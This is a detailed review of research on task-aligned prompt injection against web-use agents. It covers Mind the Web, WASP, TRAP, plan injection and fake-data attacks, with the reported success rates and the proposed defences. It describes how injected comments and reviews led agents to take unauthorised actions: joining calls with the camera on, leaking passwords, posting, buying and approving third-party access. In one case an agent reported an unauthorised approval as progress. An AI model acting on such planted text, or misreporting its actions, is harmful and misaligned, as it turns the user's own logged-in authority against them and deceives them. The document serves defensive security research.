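# Mind the Web: task-aligned prompt injection against web-use agents

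## How web-use agents work and why web pages can mislead them

A web-use agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and operates a browser to carry out a user's task, such as summarising an article, comparing prices or filling in a form. Strangers write much of the text on those pages, including comments, product reviews and advertisements. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party places in such text for a model to read while working for someone else. If the model follows the instruction, the third party can act through the user's browser.

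In *Mind the Web* (2025), Avishag Shapira and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel studied "task-aligned injections", which are worded as help with the user's task. The paper has two versions, which differ enough that figures from one do not apply to the other. For version 1 (June 2025), the researchers wrote the attacks by hand, sorted the harmful results ("payloads") into nine types, and tested the attacks on four agents: Do Browser, Browser Use, OpenOperator and OpenAI Operator. For version 2 (October 2025), they trained a language model to generate the injections, added Perplexity Comet as a fifth agent, and measured a success rate above 80%.

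### The agent's loop

An agent works in a loop. Its program reads the open page and sends a language model a prompt containing what it read, the user's task, the available actions (click, type, scroll, open an address) and usually a record of earlier steps. The model returns an action, and the program performs it in the browser. The page changes, and the loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

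A web-use agent receives the user's request and text written by strangers in the same prompt. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes a case in Firefox's AI mode where this is unusually easy to see. When a user clicks the summary button, Firefox combines the page's title, its text and a request to summarise it into a prompt, which it shows in the chat window. The study's test page held two short sentences about a fictional Alice and her cats. If a commenter had added a third containing an instruction, it would have gone into the same prompt. Tags mark where the page's text begins and ends, but only the model's training can stop it from following instructions between them. Firefox's assistant cannot act on pages, so the worst outcome there is a bad summary, whereas an agent that can click and type could do more harm.

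Some agents read a page's document object model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of headings, links, buttons and text fields. Others take a screenshot and pass it to a model that can interpret images. OpenAI Operator relied on screenshots, and OpenOperator combined screenshots with the DOM.

The choice affects what an attacker can hide. The structure may contain text that no person sees. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI's browser) and Claude for Chrome (Anthropic's extension) both picked up hidden page elements. Claude for Chrome and Atlas's Agent Mode, in which Atlas acts on pages by itself, could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Screenshots leave out hidden text, but they still show an attacker's visible comments, and Shapira and colleagues placed some of their version 1 instructions inside images.

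### Three types of agent, and what became of the five products

The damage a misled agent can do depends mainly on whose browser it operates. An extension-based agent runs inside the user's own browser and shares the browser's permissions, including access to every site where the user is already logged in. Do Browser, a Chrome extension, is of this type, and it can also access local files if the user allows that. It is still on the market. Its Chrome Web Store page shows an update on 8 May 2026, and the directory AI Agent Store lists a further release on 23 September.

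Perplexity Comet is a complete browser, but it belongs with the extension-based agents. *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, by the security company Varonis, describes it as a browser built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, with an agent that works through an extension Perplexity installs by default. Comet also uses the user's logins. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, researchers steered Comet into a user's logged-in password manager without exploiting any software flaw. Comet remains in use, and Tabbit (2026), which makes a competing browser, reported that on 4 August a US appeals court lifted an injunction that had kept Comet's agent off Amazon.

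Browser Use is a local clean-browser agent. It opens a fresh browser on the user's computer without the user's logins, though it may hold credentials or cookies while a task runs. It can access local files by default, so the clean browser protects the user's accounts better than their documents. Developers also build their own agents with Browser Use, and Promptfoo's *Adaptive Web Agent Prompt Injection*, an entry in a vulnerability database, lists such agents among those that pages containing injected prompts can redirect.

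A remote isolated agent runs its browser on a provider's server. Browserbase's OpenOperator, the most isolated of the five, has no access to the user's files or sessions and keeps no memory between runs. An attacker can still halt its task, trap it in a loop, send it to another site or corrupt its answer, because none of these attacks requires a login.

OpenAI Operator was also remote, but it was semi-stateful, meaning it could keep logins from one session to the next. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company launched it on 23 January 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT agent on 17 July, a month after version 1 appeared. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now lists that successor as "no longer available" and directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser. OpenAI still uses the same design. In *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it describes a browser separate from the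 one on the user's device, with its own cookies and signed-in sessions. Users have been able to sign in to websites through it since 25 August 2026, as Notebookcheck reported, and the session then stays on a computer at OpenAI.

### What the attacker can do

The attacker in *Mind the Web* can post a comment, a review or an advertisement on a site that an agent may visit, but cannot run code on the page, change the user's request or see the model's reasoning. The attacker therefore has to guess the user's task from the kind of page. For version 1, Shapira and colleagues built a site called City-Explorer, with information on European cities and a comment section. They posted there as a visitor would, then asked the agents to do ordinary tasks such as summarizing the page.

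This is a realistic amount of access. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent gives a very similar example, in which a malicious comment directs an agent looking for a restaurant to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a hostile site. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that text in user comments could mislead Comet. They work for Brave, which was developing a rival assistant.

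Another assumption is that the user sets the task and does not watch, which fits some products better than others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, puts Comet at the highest level of autonomy it records, because Comet proceeds on its own once a user has started it. ChatGPT agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, and on certain sites it had a "watch mode" that required user supervision. An attacker targeting such an agent has to get past the confirmation step as well as the model.

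### Earlier attacks on web agents

Researchers had already studied third-party manipulation in general before *Mind the Web*, so Shapira and colleagues are wrong to call the attack surface "previously unexplored" in that broad sense. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* and showed that text planted in outside material could take control of applications built on language models. *AdvAgent* (2024) trained a model on successful and failed attempts to write injections against a web agent whose inner workings the researchers could not see, and tested it on 440 tasks. The Environmental Injection Attack, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, used planted content that adapted to the surrounding page. In tests on 177 steps from realistic websites, it stole specific personal details in up to 70% of attempts.

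In April 2025, two months before version 1 of *Mind the Web*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced *WASP*, a benchmark from Meta. They argued that existing studies of web agents often pursued a single goal, used injections that were too easy or not truly malicious, and gave the attacker unreasonable access.

Those complaints also help show what was new in *Mind the Web*. Shapira and colleagues attacked products that people could install or subscribe to, pursued many different harms, and limited the attacker to what a commenter can do. They also worded their injections as assistance. The trained generator in version 2 is less novel, given *AdvAgent*, although it is trained without costly live runs of the agent under attack.

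### Why browser security does not stop it

Browsers have long had to cope with hostile pages. W3C, the body that sets web standards, points out that a website's response can include scripts, which the browser runs on the user's device. The main protections therefore govern what code may do. The same-origin policy prevents a script from one origin from reading or changing a page from another. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. If a user has a bank's site and a malicious site open in two tabs, the malicious site cannot see the user's balance. Script filters remove or disarm code in what visitors post, so that a comment appears as text and never runs. A content security policy, which a site sends with its pages, lists the places from which the browser may load scripts and other material.

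An injection in a comment passes all three because it contains no code, only text that the browser correctly displays. If the model follows the suggestion after reading it, the agent opens another site and clicks or types there. That site receives a normal request from a browser that is logged in as the user. No script needs to cross from one origin to another, because the agent itself moves between the sites, as it must for any task that involves two websites.

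Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* also concludes that an attacker who can influence a logged-in agent doesn't need to steal cookies, even though browsers still keep each site's cookies separate. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits (2026) divides an agentic browser (one with a built-in language-model assistant) into four zones of trust, including the chat and the provider's servers. It attributes the danger to data that moves between zones without adequate controls.

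In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers, one of them in two modes, on pages that displayed a second site in an embedded frame. The same-origin policy would stop a script on such a page from reading the frame, but Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all read it. The assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not, and neither did Atlas without Agent Mode. The assistants followed no common rule about what they could read. Edge's, for example, ignored frames but read the user's other tabs without asking permission.

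They then built an attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. When the user asks for a summary of a page, hidden instructions are not needed: text on the page directs the agent to include the framed site's content and enter the summary into a form that automatically submits it to the attacker. The attack also worked in the other direction, with the embedded frame stealing from the page around it, as a malicious advertisement might. This is more worrying because sites with private data usually block other sites from framing them but often carry advertisements.

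OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end injection. The objection has some force, because in their basic test of whether an agent would obey a page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner had the user ask it to do what the page instructed. That is easier than hijacking an agent whose user asked for something else. But they were studying what the browser would prevent once an injection had succeeded, and Atlas in Agent Mode prevented very little. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, it set 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working and moved its agent functions into ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension.

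Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read across origins and act on pages, but their models refused to follow the page's instructions in the same test. Roesner and Kohlbrenner find this little reassurance, because the protection between sites is then only as strong as the model's resistance to injection, and they had not tried a sophisticated injection. They advise users to avoid agentic browsers for now.

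## How a task-aligned injection redirects an agent

An indirect prompt injection can openly tell the model to drop the user's request and do something else. Such an order plainly conflicts with the request, and filters can look for its typical phrases. A task-aligned injection leaves the request in place and presents the attacker's goal as a step towards completing it. Shapira and colleagues describe several disguises, including a notice that the page is out of date, a tip for getting a fuller result, and a false confirmation that prompts the agent to run an extra check.

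A task-aligned injection makes the attacker's instruction appear to serve the user's goal, so the agent can seemingly follow both the instruction and the user's request. An overt command to do something else would force the agent to choose between them.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) redirected agents with two sentences of text on a web page. He built the agents on Browser Use with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and asked them to summarise the page. The test environment treated the agent's browser as that of a signed-in user. The two sentences presented an access review as an obstacle to the work, and the agents opened the review and approved a third party's access to the user's account. Across this scenario and a similar one, the unauthorised action succeeded in all 73 attack runs without a defence, although the injected text never told the model to disregard its task. When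 Hossen put a harmless note in the same place, the agents did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs. In one attack run, GPT-5.5 reported the approval to the user as progress.

### The four stages in one example

Shapira and colleagues divide the attack into injection, perception, interpretation and execution. In one harmless version 1 demonstration, a comment on City-Explorer, their test site about European cities, sent OpenAI Operator to the BBC's website, which stood in for any site an attacker might choose. They do not quote the user's request for this run, so the steps below assume the user asked for a summary of the page, one of their usual tasks.

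The injection happens before the agent reaches the page. The attacker posts a comment, disguised as a system note, that describes the page as "deprecated" and links to an "updated" version.

Perception begins when Operator takes a screenshot, which shows the city guide and the comment together. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of attacks on web agents, gives a compact description of what the model then works from. At step *t*, the agent chooses its next action on the basis of the history

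*h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ},

where *x* is the user's request, each *o* is something the agent observed, such as a screenshot, and each *a* is an action it took. The attacker's comment is now part of *o*₁, in the same history as the request. One clue to its origin survives. The note appears among visitors' comments, which is an odd place for a site's owner to announce that a page is obsolete.

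At the interpretation stage, the history contains only the request and the first screenshot. The model cannot check whether the page is out of date. But the request is about this page, the screenshot shows a working travel guide, and the link's address, if visible, shows that the supposed new version belongs to a news organisation. Any of this could have led the model to ignore the note or ask the user about it. Operator's model apparently took the note as a correction that changed the task from summarising this page to summarising its latest version.

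The browser then opens the BBC's site. Shapira and colleagues point out that opening a page is so ordinary that an agent may treat it as a helpful step and not ask for confirmation. When the loop runs again, the model has another chance to correct course. Its history now includes the request, the city guide, its decision to leave and a news page that clearly doesn't replace the guide. A person would probably go back at this point. Shapira and colleagues report that Operator went to the BBC instead of dealing with the City-Explorer page, and they mention no attempt to return.

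The attack becomes dangerous at this stage because the browser is logged in. Hossen compares the agent to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that uses one party's authority on targets chosen by another. Here, the authority comes from the user's session, and the injected text on the page determines which button the agent clicks.

### What the model fails to notice

Shapira and colleagues attribute the attack's success to a gap in the models' contextual reasoning. The models correctly recognised that they were reading a travel site, but did not flag a comment that sent them to an unrelated site for "additional information". On this view, a model can identify what a page is about and still miss that a proposed refinement does not fit the task.

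Mind the Web infers this from the agents' behaviour and does not test it. The BBC run would look the same whether the model was obeying any instruction it found on the page or had considered the note carefully and believed it. An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the attacker's goal fixed and changing only how well the injection fits the task. Version 1 remarks informally on how wording affected Operator's warnings, but does not make this comparison.

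Agents' written reasoning gives a little more evidence that they treat an attacker's step as part of the user's task, as Shapira and colleagues would expect. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a trace in which the model DeepSeek-R1, looking for a deadline in an email, described an injected button as a way to reveal the content. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 interpreted a fake policy notice as blocking the rest of a page. Do Browser's displayed reasoning in version 1 similarly justified joining an attacker's video call as a way to "get a better summary". But these are selected examples, and a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its action.

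Better reasoning would also solve only part of the problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that an agent often lacks the evidence to tell a false claim from a true one. Their example is an email asking for a travel refund and stating that the department head has approved it. An attacker can exploit an agent that accepts all such claims, but an agent that rejects them all will ignore real approvals. Similarly, web pages do go out of date, and their owners do post links to new versions. The mismatch between the BBC and a city guide was evidence that Operator's model could have used, and a link to another city guide would have provided much less.

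### Does a closer fit make the attack stronger?

*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) came close to making the missing comparison. It studied "plan injection", in which an attacker inserts steps into the plan an agent has stored for the user's task. Its main target was Agent-E, which has a planner that breaks a request into steps and a separate component that carries them out in the browser.

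In one group of tests, the inserted steps were meant to send the user's private data to an outside site. The attack never worked when the steps were unrelated to the request. It succeeded 35.6% of the time when they shared the request's subject, and 53.3% of the time when they formed a "context-chained injection", in which each step gives a reason for the next. For example, a recipe search might lead to restaurants that serve the dish, then to the user's address to find the nearest one, and then to passing that address on. Patlan and colleagues use the label "task-aligned" only for steps that merely share the subject. The BBC comment is closer to a short chain, because it also gives a reason for leaving the page.

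On a second set of 45 browsing tasks, chaining raised the success rate from 20.6% to 46% against Agent-E and from 31% to 63% against Browser Use, which has no separate planner.

These percentages are weak evidence about injections in web page comments. Someone who posts a comment normally cannot edit an agent's stored plan, and the agents seem to have given that plan more weight than page content. Two prompt-based defences sharply reduced the success of ordinary injections from pages, but plan injection remained effective. The agents also ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old. The ranking is more informative than the rates. For the same attacker goal, the attack succeeded more often when it was better connected to the user's request.

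Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, found a similar pattern in newer models and in text that agents came across while working. Their agents operated a computer's command line. In each task, a file or message contained a hint that the agent needed, next to a harmless instruction that it did not need. The model MiniMax-M2.7 resisted the unneeded instruction 88% of the time when it contained nothing specific to the task, 68% when it matched the general workspace, and 50% when it was highly relevant to the task. Two models followed the unneeded instruction 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the useful hint was present, so an instruction seems to gain credibility from useful information beside it, much as a comment might under a useful city guide.

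The same experiments cast doubt on another part of Shapira and colleagues' explanation, that current language models share fundamental limitations. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 94% of the unneeded instructions, while GPT-5.5 resisted only 27%. Opus 4.7 completed 70% of the original tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 73%, so general ability does not explain the difference. In one example, Opus 4.7 ignored the instruction because it had not come from the user, whereas GPT-5.5 listed it as a requirement. So at least one model can often tell the user's instructions from others, which Operator's model failed to do. However, Mavali and colleagues did not use malicious instructions, and an attacker who kept adjusting the text might do better against Opus 4.7.

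In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with injections that asked for a slightly wrong version of the right result, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. In tasks based on documents, these injections succeeded more often than unrelated ones on every model, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. This is weaker support than it looks, because the two kinds of injection asked for different things and neither tried to sound helpful. Gong and colleagues say that their results do not show better success for an attacker with a fixed goal, who may want something a slightly wrong result can't provide, such as a password.

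### Why refusals in chat are a poor guide

A model that behaves cautiously as a chatbot may be less cautious when it runs a browser. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from research showing that web agents are more vulnerable than standalone language models, even when both use the same safety-trained models.

They attribute the gap to many differences between an agent and a standalone model. They propose studying an agent component by component, because a simple success rate often doesn't show such details. They also warn that an agent's greater flexibility may expose it to a wider range of adversarial user input.

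A task-aligned injection poses a different threat, though, because the user's request is innocent and the model has to recognise that someone else added one of the steps, rather than recognise a bad request from the user. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help much, since visiting a news site is harmless in itself. The study therefore supports only the limited conclusion that developers cannot assume a model that behaves well in chat will also behave well as an agent.

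### Why open-ended requests leave more room

Shapira and colleagues consider the attack especially effective when the user makes a broad request, such as summarising a page or completing a task. The agent then has to plan the steps itself. The user has not said which sites it may visit or what counts as finished, so an extra step breaks no explicit instruction. The same step would be easier to spot if the user had asked the agent to copy three named values into a form.

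In Hossen's second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide contained an injected instruction to register a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends data. The user had delegated setup work in general but had never chosen where the account's billing events should go, so the page's author made that choice instead.

Version 1 does not compare broad and narrow requests systematically. Its best evidence for a difference is that Operator posted an unwanted comment much more readily when the user had told it to handle the summary "end-to-end". Patlan and colleagues offer indirect support. They tested 15 tasks of each type, with five runs per task, and found that steps sharing the request's subject changed Agent-E's answer 94.7% of the time on opinion questions but only 18.7% of the time on factual ones. Unlike most opinion questions,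 a factual question has an answer that can contradict the attacker. A summary falls somewhere between the two.

A narrow request does not reliably protect against this either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that agents interpret vague delegation broadly and charitably when they have no history with the user. But in one of their tests, the user asked only for a summary of some emails, and Llama 3.3 70B still sent a reply in 49.8% of cases. The rate rose only to 54.0% when the email falsely claimed authority for the reply, so most of the overstepping in that test did not depend on a deceptive claim.

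### Generating the injections automatically

For version 2, Shapira and colleagues trained their generator on examples of both successful and failed injections, as *AdvAgent* had done. With the trained generator, people no longer have to write each injection by hand.

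## What the experiments showed and how later agents fared

For version 1, Shapira and colleagues planted all their instructions in the text or images of comments on City-Explorer. They used test accounts whenever an attack led an agent to Twitter or Facebook.

Do Browser and Browser Use let the user choose the language model. The researchers list GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and "Claude 3.5 Opus" among those they tried. The last name must be a mistake, because Anthropic never released a Claude 3.5 Opus. It had released Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in May 2025, Claude Opus 4, and it is impossible to tell from the paper which model the researchers meant.

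### The nine payloads

| Payload | Harm | What the attack requires | Agent on which version 1 documents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Turns on the camera or microphone | Permission the user gave a site earlier | Do Browser |
| P2 | Extracts private information, such as emails | A logged-in session, stored credentials or valid cookies | None |
| P3 | Steals login details | Passwords that the browser fills in, or a logged-in session that allows a password reset | Do Browser |
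| P4 | Sends local files to the attacker | Access to the computer's files | Browser Use |
| P5 | Makes the agent abandon its task | Nothing further | None |
| P6 | Traps the agent in an endless loop | Nothing further | OpenOperator |
| P7 | Acts in the user's name, for example by posting | A logged-in session, stored credentials or valid cookies | Do Browser, OpenAI Operator |
| P8 | Sends the agent to a site the attacker chose | Nothing further | OpenAI Operator |
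| P9 | Makes the agent give the user false information | Nothing further | OpenAI Operator |

In one attack, the attacker wrote in a comment that joining a video meeting would produce a better summary of the page. Do Browser opened Google Meet and joined the attacker's meeting with the user's camera and microphone on. This works only if the user has already allowed Google Meet to use the camera and microphone, but anyone who regularly holds meetings there will have done so.

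Operator's unwanted comment did less damage, but Operator was a more cautious product. A user who was logged in to City-Explorer asked for a summary, mentioned going out for coffee, and told the agent to handle the job "end-to-end". Operator posted a silly comment under the user's name, saying among other things that it was "not a robot parrot". It did not ask for approval or warn of a possible injection.

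Do Browser also revealed a Facebook password that the browser had filled in and sent it to the researchers' server. In another test, it posted a false confession of theft on Twitter. Browser Use sent the researchers the computer's hosts file, which matches site names to network addresses. That file rarely contains secrets, but an agent that can send it can probably send more sensitive files. OpenOperator kept refreshing a page for several minutes, waiting for content that never came, and then crashed. Operator, asked about a page on European cities, returned a summary about New York.

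Version 1 documents no case of P2, although reading a user's private messages is one of the most obvious things an attacker might want. In a similar attack on Operator in 2025, Rehberger had used text in a GitHub issue to send the agent to a site that extracted the user's private data, according to *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*.

### How often the attacks worked

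The documented cases show only that an attack worked at least once. To measure how often attacks succeed, Shapira and colleagues ran 20 trials on Browser Use for each combination of payload and model. The attack success rate (the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) was 90–100% for denial of service and phishing, and 80–100% for file theft and social media posts. "Denial of service" could mean P5, P6 or both.

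Twenty trials leave considerable uncertainty. If an attack succeeds *k* times in *n* trials, so that *p* = *k*/*n*, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for the true rate, suitable for small samples) is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The confidence interval is about 58% to 92% for 16 successes in 20 trials, and about 84% to 100% for 20 in 20. Because the intervals overlap, the trials can't firmly establish that stealing a file is harder than redirecting the agent, although it probably is. The intervals also account only for chance variation between repeats of the same test, not for differences between City-Explorer and other websites, which may well be larger.

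Version 2's overall rate was more than 80% across five agents, and the rate for each payload was between 79% and 85%. This is broader evidence than version 1's trials on a single agent. But version 2's injections came from the trained generator, so its similar percentages do not replicate version 1's results.

### What the figures leave open

Shapira and colleagues give no success rate for the camera attack, or for any attack on Do Browser, OpenOperator or Operator. A reader of version 1's abstract could easily conclude that the camera attack works at least 80% of the time, because the 80–100% range comes right after a list of harms, tested on four agents, that includes camera activation and password leakage. They say Operator's defences made complex or high-risk actions significantly harder, and that the team still got past them several times. They don't say how often they failed, so a success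 rate can't be calculated.

The simpler attacks tended to work immediately with identical text on different models, but the researchers occasionally had to reword the more complex ones slightly. The reported rates may therefore come from injections that the researchers had already adjusted until they worked. I would not count this heavily against the paper, since an attacker can install Browser Use and practise on it too.

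Using a single site matters more. The researchers designed that site, City-Explorer, placed the comment on it and chose the request. On a busy public site, moderators might delete such a comment, or the agent might read only the first few of several hundred.

Version 1 also doesn't compare its attacks with plain override commands, which tell the agent to drop its task, so its results don't show how much of the success came from the helpful wording. The models of early 2025 might have obeyed an override command on the same page almost as often.

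### Starting an attack and finishing it

WASP, the benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, distinguishes between an agent starting to follow an injection and completing the attacker's goal. A single success rate can obscure cases where an agent does the first but not the second.

The benchmark uses working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code. Evtimov and colleagues wrote 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on an account. They paired each goal with two ordinary requests and two forms of injection, for 84 tests per agent. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the injection diverted the agent, and a program checked whether the attack achieved its goal.

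Agents started to follow the injection in 16–86% of tests but completed the attacker's goal in only 0–17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest figures for both. Evtimov and colleagues call the low completion rate "security through incompetence", because the hijacked agents often got confused or returned to the user's request. Without any attack, the same agents completed only 2–21% of a set of ordinary tasks on the two sites.

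This helps explain why version 1's rates are so much higher. Several of its payloads take very few steps. A redirection is complete once the agent follows a link to the attacker's site, whereas deleting a project takes several correct steps. Agents have also become far more capable since early 2025, so users can no longer rely on a hijacked agent failing before it completes the attacker's task.

WASP also includes part of the comparison missing from version 1. Evtimov and colleagues wrote two versions of their injections, both loud and urgent, and named the user's request in only one. They tested both on models whose system prompt warned against such instructions. GPT-4o started to follow the injection in 23% of tests when the injection named the request and 7% when it did not. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 50% and 32%. Neither model completed more than three of the 84 attacks with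 either wording.

### Small changes in wording

Karolina Korgul and colleagues ran a larger test for TRAP, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They ran 630 tests on each of six models, pairing each of 18 ordinary tasks with each of 35 injection templates. The tasks took place on copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the injected button or link, because the attacker would then control what the agent read.

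The attacks' average success rate was 25%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 43%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 17%, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-5. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore be due to incompetence, which also protected the agents in WASP.

Korgul and colleagues then took the two most vulnerable tasks and changed up to a fifth of the injected text to refer to the user's request. The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar site and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food delivery site. Against GPT-5, successes on the calendar site rose only from one in 35 to two in 35, and every attempt on the delivery site failed with either wording. The researchers warn against generalising from such a small sample.

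Mind the Web tested five manipulation methods, each in 756 tests. Override commands were the least successful, working in 110 tests, or about 15%. The most successful method, a fixed closing passage meant to steer the model, worked in 31%. Every injection also included a persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority, so the tests don't isolate the effect of an override command. The results are still consistent with the claim that misleading an agent is easier than commanding it.

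TRAP probably favours the attacker by allowing injected buttons, which accounted for 78% of the successful attacks. In a controlled comparison on the email site, buttons succeeded 46–66% of the time and links only 6–9%. Many comment sections accept text and links but no working buttons, so someone limited to posting comments might do considerably worse than the 25% average.

### A fake review that made agents buy things

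By July 2026, researchers at Seoul National University had found a way to misdirect newer agents without suggesting anything to them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity (a coding agent that can also browse) and the browser extension Nanobrowser.

These agents give the model a text summary of the page in which every element has a number. To click an element, the model returns its number, and the program clicks it. The researchers posted a product review that imitated an entry in this summary. The fake entry looked like a button for reading more but carried the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model tried to open the rest of them, and the program clicked "Buy Now".

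Claude in Chrome asked the user to approve the click without saying what it would click. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gave page elements random identifiers that an attacker could not predict. Choi adds in *Agent Data Injection* that the attack still works with Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than those in the paper.

The review contains false data about the page and no advice about the task, so this is not a task-aligned injection. But in both kinds of attack the agent appears to be doing what the user asked, so a check for open disobedience would not detect either.

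Choi and colleagues also ran 935 existing injected instructions against an agent using GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking and similar services, to measure how far this kind of attack has declined. With no defence beyond the model's own training, the instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, while 108 attacks that used forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time.

The 0.2% figure is encouraging for familiar attacks but weak evidence about new ones, because the instructions came from a public benchmark and an attacker can write others. Hossen's access-review injection, for example, always worked against undefended agents, including those that used the newer GPT-5.5.

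### Injections on live websites

Attackers already use prompt injections outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found them on thousands of web pages. Most came from a fairly small set of templates, which suggests that people copy existing text and seldom tailor it to a particular task.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company found on live sites, one of which closely resembles a task-aligned injection. A site posing as documentation for a programming library told agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The payment would seem routine to an agent looking for help with that library. The other site impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and used hidden text to tell models to ignore earlier instructions and treat the site as genuine.

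Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox. Four models made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate in one test condition. No model accepted it when it also had the official site for comparison.

The campaigns show that criminals are trying this, but not that they profit from it. The cryptocurrency wallet on the documentation site had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the site, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier attacks. These attackers also had more control than someone who can only comment on another person's page, because they ran whole websites and had pushed them up the search results.

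There is less evidence about the newest models. The security company PromptArmor tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resists most existing tests but is not immune. These business tasks also differ considerably from reading a comment on a travel site.

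### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The rates of 80–100% in version 1, 25% in TRAP and 0.2% for GPT-5.2 do not show that agents have become safe, because the tests define a successful attack differently. Suppose an agent clicks an attacker's link, looks at the page and returns to its task. Under TRAP, this would count as a success for the attacker. Under WASP, it would probably count as a diversion but not a completed attack. In version 1, it would be a success if the attack aimed to redirect the agent and a failure if it aimed to steal files.

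The tests also differ in how much help the attacker gets. Shapira and colleagues could reword an injection that failed, whereas TRAP's average includes every template, however weak. A real attacker would choose the best template, so an average can understate the danger, while a success rate for one polished injection on one favorable site can overstate it.

Finally, the models, the agents built around them and the websites all changed from one test to the next, so comparisons within a single test are more reliable than comparisons across tests. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 faced the same 630 combinations in TRAP, so the gap between 13% and 43% reflects a real difference between the two models on those attacks.

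## The proposed defences and how they have fared

Version 1 of *Mind the Web* proposes eleven defences, but Shapira and colleagues did not test any of them. Other researchers have since tested several similar designs, and Google has added a defence to Chrome that closely resembles one of the eleven. The paper groups its proposals into oversight, limits on execution, and task-aware reasoning.

| Group | Measure | Payloads it is meant to address | Main cost or weakness |
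|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | User confirmation | P1–P4, P7, P8 | Interrupts the user |
| Oversight | Logging and alerts | P1–P4, P6–P8 | Records harm without preventing it |
| Oversight | Identifying agents to websites | P7 | Needs a shared technical standard |
| Execution | Least privilege | P1–P4, P7, P8 | Can block legitimate work |
| Execution | Rate limits | P1–P4, P6–P8 | Cannot stop a single harmful action |
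| Execution | Injection detection | P1–P9 | Misses reworded attacks and adds delay |
| Reasoning | Judge model | P1–P4, P7, P8 | Lacks context and adds delay |
| Reasoning | Repeated-action check | P6 | Can block legitimate retries |
| Reasoning | Comparing answers to varied questions | P9 | Runs the task several times |
| Reasoning | Fine-tuning | P1–P9 | Needs frequent updates |
| Reasoning | Agreement among several models | P1–P9 | Multiplies the computing cost |

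Only the three measures meant to cover everything address P5, in which the agent abandons its task.

### Oversight by users and websites

User confirmation requires the agent to ask for approval before a sensitive step, such as submitting a form or turning on a camera. This works best when the step is obviously serious, and a redirection to another site often isn't.

In Operator, OpenAI combined confirmations with injection detection and a model fine-tuned on safety data for web agents. Operator therefore sometimes stopped for approval of steps that the user expected it to take alone, which defeats part of the purpose of delegating a task. The safeguards made serious actions harder to trigger, but Shapira and colleagues found that they did not stop every attack. Operator also asked for approval less often when told to finish a job unaided, so users who wanted more convenience got less protection.

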